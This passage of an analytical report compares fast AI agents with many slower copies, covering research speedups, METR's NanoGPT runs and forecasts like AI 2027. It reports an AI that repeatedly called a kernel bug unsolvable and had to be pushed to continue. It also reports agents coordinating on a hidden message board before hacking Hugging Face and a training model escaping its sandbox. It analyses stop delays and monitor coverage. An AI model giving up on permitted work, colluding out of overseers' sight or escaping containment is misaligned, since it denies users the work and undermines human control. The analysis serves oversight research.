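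The AI also depended on Torvalds. Several times it declared the problem unsolvable and suggested writing a report instead, and he told it to keep going. A faster agent with the same habits would have given up sooner. It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug* found no information on which model he used, and a stronger one might have needed less pushing. Nakamura also sees the opposite danger, that a fast agent with a bad plan can do a lot of useless work before anyone notices. He suggests that before each test, the agent write down what it expects to see and what result would make it stop.

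### What AI researchers expected

Waiting matters a great deal in AI research, because faster research could produce better agents, which could speed up research again. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 copies who had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much intellectual labour. In this scenario, the copies ran on their own chips, and the supply of chips for experiments kept growing at its recent rate.

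| Researcher | Speedup of one large project | Speedup of AI progress over several years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10 times |

All these figures are far below 900, and most of the researchers said the main reason was the time it takes to run experiments. If thinking became almost instant but experiments took as long as before, a speedup of 1.5 would mean that two thirds of the original time had been spent waiting, and a speedup of 20 would mean that only a twentieth had.

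Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. One of the five said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more ideas would not speed up research enormously. Another could list many promising changes to a model's design, data and training, but all would need testing. More chips would shorten the queue, but they would speed up each experiment only as far as its work can be split among them.

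The researchers disagreed most about how much the need for experiments could fall with better thinking. One thought that running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5%, and another thought the speedup would be tenfold. Small experiments would gain the most from fast agents, because their code often takes longer to write than to run. But some methods work only on large models. Training with human feedback, for example, improved GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for GPT-2.

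Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold, partly because the researchers defined bugs differently. The broader definition included running a whole experiment and then realising that it addressed the wrong question. A researcher with 30 times as long to think beforehand might avoid more of those mistakes. One interviewee expected bigger gains in adapting finished models to particular jobs, which takes little computing power but a lot of skilled labour. Another pointed to robotics, where real-world data is scarce, and thought the best use of so much thinking might be to design laboratories that produce results faster.

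The estimates were given in March 2024 by five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, which Forethought acknowledges is a small and biased sample. The question also combined speed with numbers. A company with 900 copies of each employee at normal speed would have the same amount of labour but react more slowly to each result. If a researcher needs an eight-hour day to understand a result and plan the next experiment, one who thinks 30 times as fast needs 16 minutes. That speeds up research a lot if each experiment takes an hour, but very little if each takes three months.

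### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), argue that computing power may limit fast researchers less than people think. They compare three imaginary AI companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
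| Quality of staff | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips multiplied by years | About 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. All three companies have the same total computing power and differ only in the amount and quality of their labour.

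Greenblatt, who wrote most of the piece, expects that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so it should speed up the search for better algorithms at least tenfold, and his best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks limited computing power would keep AutomatedCorp from gaining much has to explain why SlowCorp wouldn't do almost as well as NormalCorp.

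One possible explanation is that the two steps aren't symmetrical. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps. Greenblatt doubts that AI research happens to be at a point where losing labour would do great harm but adding it would hardly help. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and it would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped being useful at just the present level. He also allows for the waste in large teams by giving AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff, while SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's.

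A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected that progress may be limited by the number of experiments nearly as large as the leading models, rather than by total computing power. That number hasn't grown much, because the models have grown along with the computing power. Researchers might never have discovered how to train reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2. Greenblatt replied that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that this would sacrifice the equivalent of a bit over four years of progress in algorithms, which a company moving 20 times as fast could make up in a few months. The commenter agreed that this was plausible.

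The thought experiment is less helpful on waiting time. AutomatedCorp seems to have 50 years to run experiments, but only one year passes outside. A training run that takes five of those 50 years on 50,000 chips would have to finish in a tenth of a year on 2.5 million chips, which is possible only if the work can be spread across that many. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the difference, but a fast researcher could not, because a training run that takes at least three months outside would use up 12.5 of AutomatedCorp's 50 years.

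The company also gives up fewer researchers for its speed than the k² rule implies. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that ten H100s could run one researcher at 50 times human speed or 50 researchers at normal speed, and they note that this leaves out the compute saved by running slowly. By the k² rule, the same chips could run about 350 researchers at normal speed. Only part of the 50-fold speedup comes from faster thinking. A factor of three comes from working around the clock, and some of the rest comes from coordinating better and giving easy tasks to weaker models, so the researchers think at most about 17 times as fast as a person at work.

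### Using the wait

The 2.5-fold limit in the first example assumes that the agent can't reduce the 40 days of waiting. While it waits for one experiment, it can prepare for the next, for example by writing the code to follow up each of three likely results. At ten times normal speed, though, this saves at most the six days the agent would otherwise spend thinking. Using the time to choose better experiments could save much more. If the agent needed only half as many, the project would take 26 days, almost four times as fast as at normal speed.

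While an agent waits for an experiment, its operator can also use its chips for something else. The agent can stop between two tokens and continue a week later without forgetting anything, as long as the operator stores its key-value cache or recomputes it. The chips can help run the experiment if it is a computation, or run other agents if it takes place in a test tube.

An agent running at ten times normal speed spends 6 of the 46 days thinking, so its chips could serve about seven similar projects in turn. Each project can have its own agent, which remembers only that work, and the operator can run whichever agent has something useful to think about. This avoids much of the trouble people have when they switch between jobs. Sharing the chips doesn't make any one project faster, though, and an owner who mainly wants many projects done has reason to compare the price of slower agents. In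 the set-up where one tenfold-faster agent replaced 307 slower ones, those 307 could each finish a project in 100 days.

Gwern concludes that a fast mind on a computer would avoid most of the problems of the sealed room. It could stay in touch with the world, switch to other work, or slow to normal speed when it had nothing to do, and it wouldn't age while it studied.

Some fields involve little waiting. A mathematician can do most of the work by thinking, and a proof checker can often respond within minutes. Waits are also short in much software work, though the delays from 18 restarts add up. OpenAI's shorter research cycles also depend on quick experiments.

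### What agents achieved on NanoGPT

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents' abilities, studied its first 77 records. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four records are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One of those agents found that a setting in the program had no effect, which people had missed for months. The record history doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the agents used or how closely people directed them.

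In July 2026, METR published its own runs, in which six AI models got 32 H100s each and could spend up to $10,000 over five days trying to beat a record of 85.56 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. The apparent gains of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came from random variation between runs. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 may well do better.

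METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. Opus 4.8 matched that rate until it had spent about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 until it had spent $2,300. Beyond those amounts, a person would have been better value. Both amounts depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. The contest's maintainer thought most of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

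If Opus 4.8 spent $10,000 evenly over the five days, it took about 40 hours to reach $3,300. A person would have needed about 21 hours of work for the same gain. In calendar days, neither would have finished much earlier than the other, because the agent worked through the night.

Even this contest involves a lot of waiting. Results vary from run to run, so METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs. That takes more than 11 minutes on one server, long enough for a model to write 34,000 tokens at 50 tokens a second. In an earlier version, each agent had a single server with eight chips. When METR gave the agents four servers and let them run experiments in parallel, they used tokens about twice as fast. If the model's speed stayed the same, they must have spent at least half their time waiting before the change, so faster thinking alone could at most have doubled their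 pace.

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Paying double for faster tokens would therefore have raised the total cost by only 10% to 30%, assuming the agent ran the same experiments. If the chips used for experiments sit idle while the agent thinks, faster thinking could also reduce the cost of renting them.

One of the human contributors told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Forethought's researchers mostly thought the bottleneck was compute, but they work on models whose training can take weeks on thousands of chips. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and most of their time went on ideas that failed. A faster agent would get through the failures and find the good ideas sooner, if it was capable of having them. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, many of them small changes to the same few settings,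 and a faster version might only have tried more of the same.

METR measured progress per dollar, which a laboratory needs to know to choose between hiring people and buying tokens. It didn't run the same model at two speeds with the same chips for experiments, so these results don't show how much sooner a faster agent would have found the same improvements.

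## Forecasts of sped-up agents and the risks drawn from them

Several influential forecasts assume that AI agents will soon think many times faster than people, and that there will be hundreds of thousands or millions of them. Most date from 2023 to 2025, before anyone sold a fast tier of a leading model, so the services of late 2026 are the first chance to check the predicted speeds. The predicted numbers of agents are harder to check, and people still disagree about whether speed or numbers would be more dangerous.

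### What the forecasters assumed

The 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 had a median of five times human speed, with a one-in-four chance of less than half human speed and the same chance of more than 20 times. Under the forecast, further speed would have little practical value beyond roughly five times. Growth in model size would also hold speed down, since in the Pythia family of open models, ten times as many weights meant about a quarter of the speed. An owner with urgent work could still reach 125 times human speed by running fewer copies, under the k² rule.

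Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used that rule in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the path to superintelligence. He expected the chips of about 2027 to support the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, or about a million at 100 times human speed. He then expected the automated researchers to make their own software faster, so that before long 100 million of them would run at 100 times human speed. His initial trade of numbers for speed looks optimistic compared with the exchange rates measured since. In the set-up where one agent running ten times faster replaced 307 slower ones, the tenfold speedup alone would reduce 100 million researchers to about 330,000.

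In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a model working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. But he expected biology to advance only about ten times faster than it otherwise would, making 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, partly because experiments would still take time.

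The most detailed forecast is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of an agent called Agent-3, which together match 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. Progress in algorithms becomes only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. A note added in July 2025 gives a median date for such a coder that is a year and a half later than the original. According to another note, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, already had a median of 2030 at publication, once he allowed for factors outside the model. Neither note changes the assumed speed.

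The speeds come from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by Dean (2025). In it, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of the year. Dean assumes that people think at 10 words a second, or 600 a minute, so his multiples of human speed are lower than they would be at 380 words a minute.

Dean also calculated how many copies the company would give up for speed on a hypothetical chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. If each of 1,000 chips holds the whole model and serves 440 agents, the company gets 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second. If the model is instead spread over groups of ten chips and each group serves ten agents, the company gets 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens a second. One agent 30 times as fast therefore replaces 440 slower ones, compared with about 160 under the k² rule.

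Even so, the fast end of that range is doubtful, because Dean assumes that exchanges between chips cause no delay. His model has 250 layers. If each layer needed four exchanges, as in Llama 3 70B, each exchange could take at most 0.75 microseconds for the model to reach that speed. Cerebras's newest system needs 2 microseconds to pass data between wafers, which would limit such a model to 500 tokens a second. The speeds Dean expects OpenBrain to use on average, 230 to 430 tokens a second, are below that limit.

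His copies also hold an average of only 20,000 tokens of text each in memory. If every agent filled a million-token context window, a chip would have room for about nine instead of 440, unless designers shrank the cache.

Speed and numbers account for little of the acceleration in AI progress in the scenario. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the copies double in number and run a little under twice as fast, so their total output grows 3.7-fold. Over the same period, the multiplier on AI progress rises from 4 to 2,000. Nearly all of that increase has to come from the agents becoming smarter, so a reader could accept every figure Dean gives for tokens and copies and still reject the 2,000.

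### How the speeds have held up

The table converts each forecast to words a minute. It takes a person's speed as 380 words a minute, except in Dean's rows, which use his own figures for the model.

| Forecast | Speed against a person, as stated | Words a minute | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 forecast, for 2030 | 5 times | 1,900 | Ordinary service is at about this level or above |
| 2023 forecast, with copies given up | 125 times | 47,500 | Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras comes close, at 44,000 |
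| Amodei, from 2026 | 10 to 100 times | 3,800 to 38,000 | Fast tiers cover most of the range |
| Aschenbrenner, from about 2027 | 100 times | 38,000 | Kimi K2.6 exceeds it, GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 34,000 |
| Dean, early 2027 | about 17 times | 10,400 | GPT-6 Astra reaches 13,500 on Ultrafast |
| Dean, end of 2027 | 50 times | 30,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 34,000 on Ultrafast |

The 2023 forecast was very accurate about the speed of ordinary service, which arrived several years early. If Ultrafast at 300 tokens a second is eight times the standard speed, GPT-6 Astra normally writes about 1,700 words a minute, 4.5 times as fast as clipped inner speech. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes about 3,500. But the forecast was too cautious about demand, since customers pay for speeds far above five times human speed, even if many of them are people who dislike waiting.

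The forecasters who expected agents to write 10 to 100 times as fast as a person thinks were right about writing speed, but that doesn't show they were right about thinking speed. Each forecast gives its speed for an agent that can replace a skilled researcher, and an agent writing nonsense could produce just as many words per minute. Words per minute also leaves out how many words a job takes and how long the agent waits for its tools, so a lead in writing speed overstates the lead over a whole job.

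Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how many agents can run that fast, and fast capacity is still scarce. The forecasters' numbers of agents look much more attainable at low speeds. By Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt, 100 million agents at 20 tokens a second would need chips drawing about 1.6 gigawatts. Dean expects the leading company to use about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027. The agents in that benchmark only fix software, which falls some way short of doing research, but it is clearly easier to run many agents than to run them fast.

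### The case for worrying about speed

In forum debates about how quickly AI could transform the world, some participants treat serial speed as the crucial advantage. They argue that adding more researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns, whereas researchers who think 10 to 100 times as fast could fit decades of work into a year. Diminishing returns matter less in that case, because the results are compared with what people would otherwise have by the same date. Theory from 2110 might be only slightly better than theory from 2100, but having either in 2031 would be an enormous jump.

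One opponent answered with the example of designing an engine. Suppose fast agents think up 1,000 designs in a day. Building them all in parallel takes a month, and testing them at high temperature and load takes another. If the agents need ten rounds, they finish in about 20 months, 60 times as fast as people, who might take 100 years. A million-fold speedup in thought would barely improve on that, since building and testing take up nearly all the time.

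The reply was that fast agents would choose different projects. They could design things to be predictable and easy to test, and spend subjective centuries deciding which few observations would make their simulations accurate. The main disagreement is over how good a simulator anyone can build from a few months of data. The opponent thought published experimental data leaves far too much uncertain, and that biology in particular would need repeated trial and error.

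Nobody has settled this question, but it matters less at present than the heated debate suggests. The opponent's figure of 60 is in the same range as the writing speeds of today's fast tiers. The two sides disagree mainly about agents thousands of times faster than people, which nobody can build yet.

In contests, however, a small speed advantage can be enough to win. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern gives the example of a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using a high-speed camera. It can see which shape a person's hand is forming and change its own in time to win every round, so it needs no strategy. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, could likewise win through superhuman control of its units, so researchers limited its speed, which nobody would do to an opponent outside games.

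In a real contest, speed helps only if the faster side can act on its lead before the slower side's next move. If a company takes a week to repair a security hole, an attacker who writes the exploit in one minute does no more damage than one who needs eight minutes. If defenders respond within minutes, the same difference could decide the outcome. Gwern also notes that a more intelligent controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

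Another of his examples, the virus, is more about copies. A virus is stupid, but it reproduces too fast for many of its opponents. The danger that impresses officials in AI 2027 is also more about copies. Each copy of OpenBrain's early-2027 agent is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies searching in parallel find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond.

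A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argued more hopefully that extremely fast agents would need special hardware, so a model that escaped onto ordinary computers would be too slow to matter, and AIs working for the authorities could hunt it down. The commenter concluded that governments should keep track of the special hardware. Another participant objected that this assumes the authorities' AIs exist, have permission to act and want to help, and that a clever enough escaped model might find ways to run well on old chips.

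The objection about old chips is now stronger, because with TileRT, eight ordinary Nvidia chips run GLM-5 at almost 60 times the speed of clipped inner speech. Tracking exotic machines would miss this speedup, though it would detect a million-fold one.

### The case for worrying about numbers

Larger models tend to run more slowly. For that reason, one participant in the forum debates expected human-level AI to be no faster than people, and perhaps ten times slower. The reply at the time was that better algorithms would soon let a smaller, faster model do the same work. So far, the reply has proved more accurate. GPT-4's much more capable successors are several times faster at standard speed than it was in early 2023. But a developer can always use the improvement to run a larger model again, and a laboratory's newest and strongest model may well be its slowest.

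Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can do AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and that their numbers alone would make progress much faster. The argument doesn't depend on how fast each researcher thinks. Diminishing returns and the supply of chips for experiments would limit the effect of adding researchers.

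The worst known failure of oversight in 2026 also didn't involve unusual speed. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". A person would have had time to notice what the agents were doing, but with so many agents at work, nobody was looking in the right place.

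A person could not keep up with even one agent's output by reading more. An agent writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3.2 million words a day, which would take a person reading 300 words a minute more than 22 eight-hour days to read. In AI 2027, humans need several days to double-check one day of Agent-3's work, so they must either see only a tiny part of it or rely heavily on other AIs. They do use an older model to help, but AI 2027 notes that this supervisor is less intelligent than the model it supervises.

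A single agent at ordinary speed already writes more than a person can read, and this was true well before anyone sold a fast tier. Making that agent six times faster adds as much text as running five more at ordinary speed, and the extra five usually cost less.

### What happens in 35 seconds

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor or a person orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. The model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the order.

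At 300 tokens a second, an agent can write 10,500 tokens in 35 seconds, equal to about 21 minutes of human thought at 380 words a minute. A hundred copies at 50 tokens a second would together write 175,000 tokens in the same time, almost 17 times as much, but each copy would get through only three and a half minutes' worth of human thought.

Whether a fast agent or many copies would be worse depends on what the agents are trying to do. The fast agent's twenty-one minutes are enough for it to notice a change, think of a response, and revise it. The copies would be better at trying a hundred passwords or sending a hundred messages. Neither gets the full benefit if its tools are slow. If every action takes two seconds to return a result, the fast agent can take at most 17 dependent steps before the stop, however well it has planned them.

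But the 35-second cutoff is only a small part of the delay in stopping an experiment. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* recounts an incident in September, before Control Room existed. A model in training found a gap in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. The run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should stop, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

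The table shows how much human thought would fit into delays of these lengths if the agents wrote continuously. The speeds are illustrative because OpenAI hasn't said how fast its model was running.

| Delay | One agent at 300 tokens a second | Each of 100 copies at 50 | All 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, from order to stop | 21 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 6 hours |
| 15 minutes, to the alert | 9 hours | 1.5 hours | 150 hours |
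| 2.5 hours, to the manual stop | 89 hours | 15 hours | 1,500 hours |

Eighty-nine hours is more than two working weeks for a person. Slowing the agent back down from 300 tokens a second to 50 would cut that to 15 hours, which is still ample time to do something harmful. Letting the monitor stop the run without waiting for a person would help far more at either speed, provided it raises few enough false alarms for researchers to tolerate it.

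### Safeguards against speed and against volume

A faster agent gets more done during any fixed delay, so alarms, automatic stops, human reactions and regular check-ins all become less effective as serial speed rises. The 2023 forecast includes a guess that an agent could work for several human-equivalent days before needing outside correction, or several hours at five times human speed. If the limit were three days of work, an agent at 36 times human speed would reach it in two hours, and a supervisor who checked once a day would miss about 11 corrections between checks.

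Monitoring agents' text depends much more on its total volume than on each agent's speed. Another model can read many tokens of an agent's writing at a time, and several monitors can share the job, so one fast agent is no harder to read than six slow ones with the same total output. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in August that safeguards need meaningful computing power, and TechSpot gives estimates of about 20% of what the monitored models use. Dean had assumed 5%, based on a monitor that used a tenth as much computing power per token as the monitored model and checked half of its text. A monitor that used a fifth as much per token and read everything would account for the 20%.

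Large numbers also make it harder to tell which agents are working together. A Control Room order stops every model working on a job, so 100 copies in a single job stop within the same 35 seconds. If the copies are spread over 100 jobs and cooperate through a hidden message board, someone first has to find out which jobs are involved. Reading each agent's text separately might not reveal the cooperation, because each note could look harmless.

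The security of a sealed environment depends less directly on how fast agents run or how many there are. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models keep trying to break out. Faster thinking doesn't weaken the seal itself, but more attempts make it more likely that one of them finds a hole. If a single attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, whether one fast agent made them or many slow ones. Copies of the same model would probably do somewhat worse, since they tend to try the same things.

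Requiring an agent to get permission before an important action works however fast the agent runs, because it has to wait for the answer. But faster agents, or more of them, send more requests, and the person reviewing those requests may start approving them without reading.

The two problems can also make each other worse. Control Room's delay comes from a cache that OpenAI added to cope with the volume of requests, so the number of agents at work is part of the reason a fast agent gets the extra 21 minutes. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.
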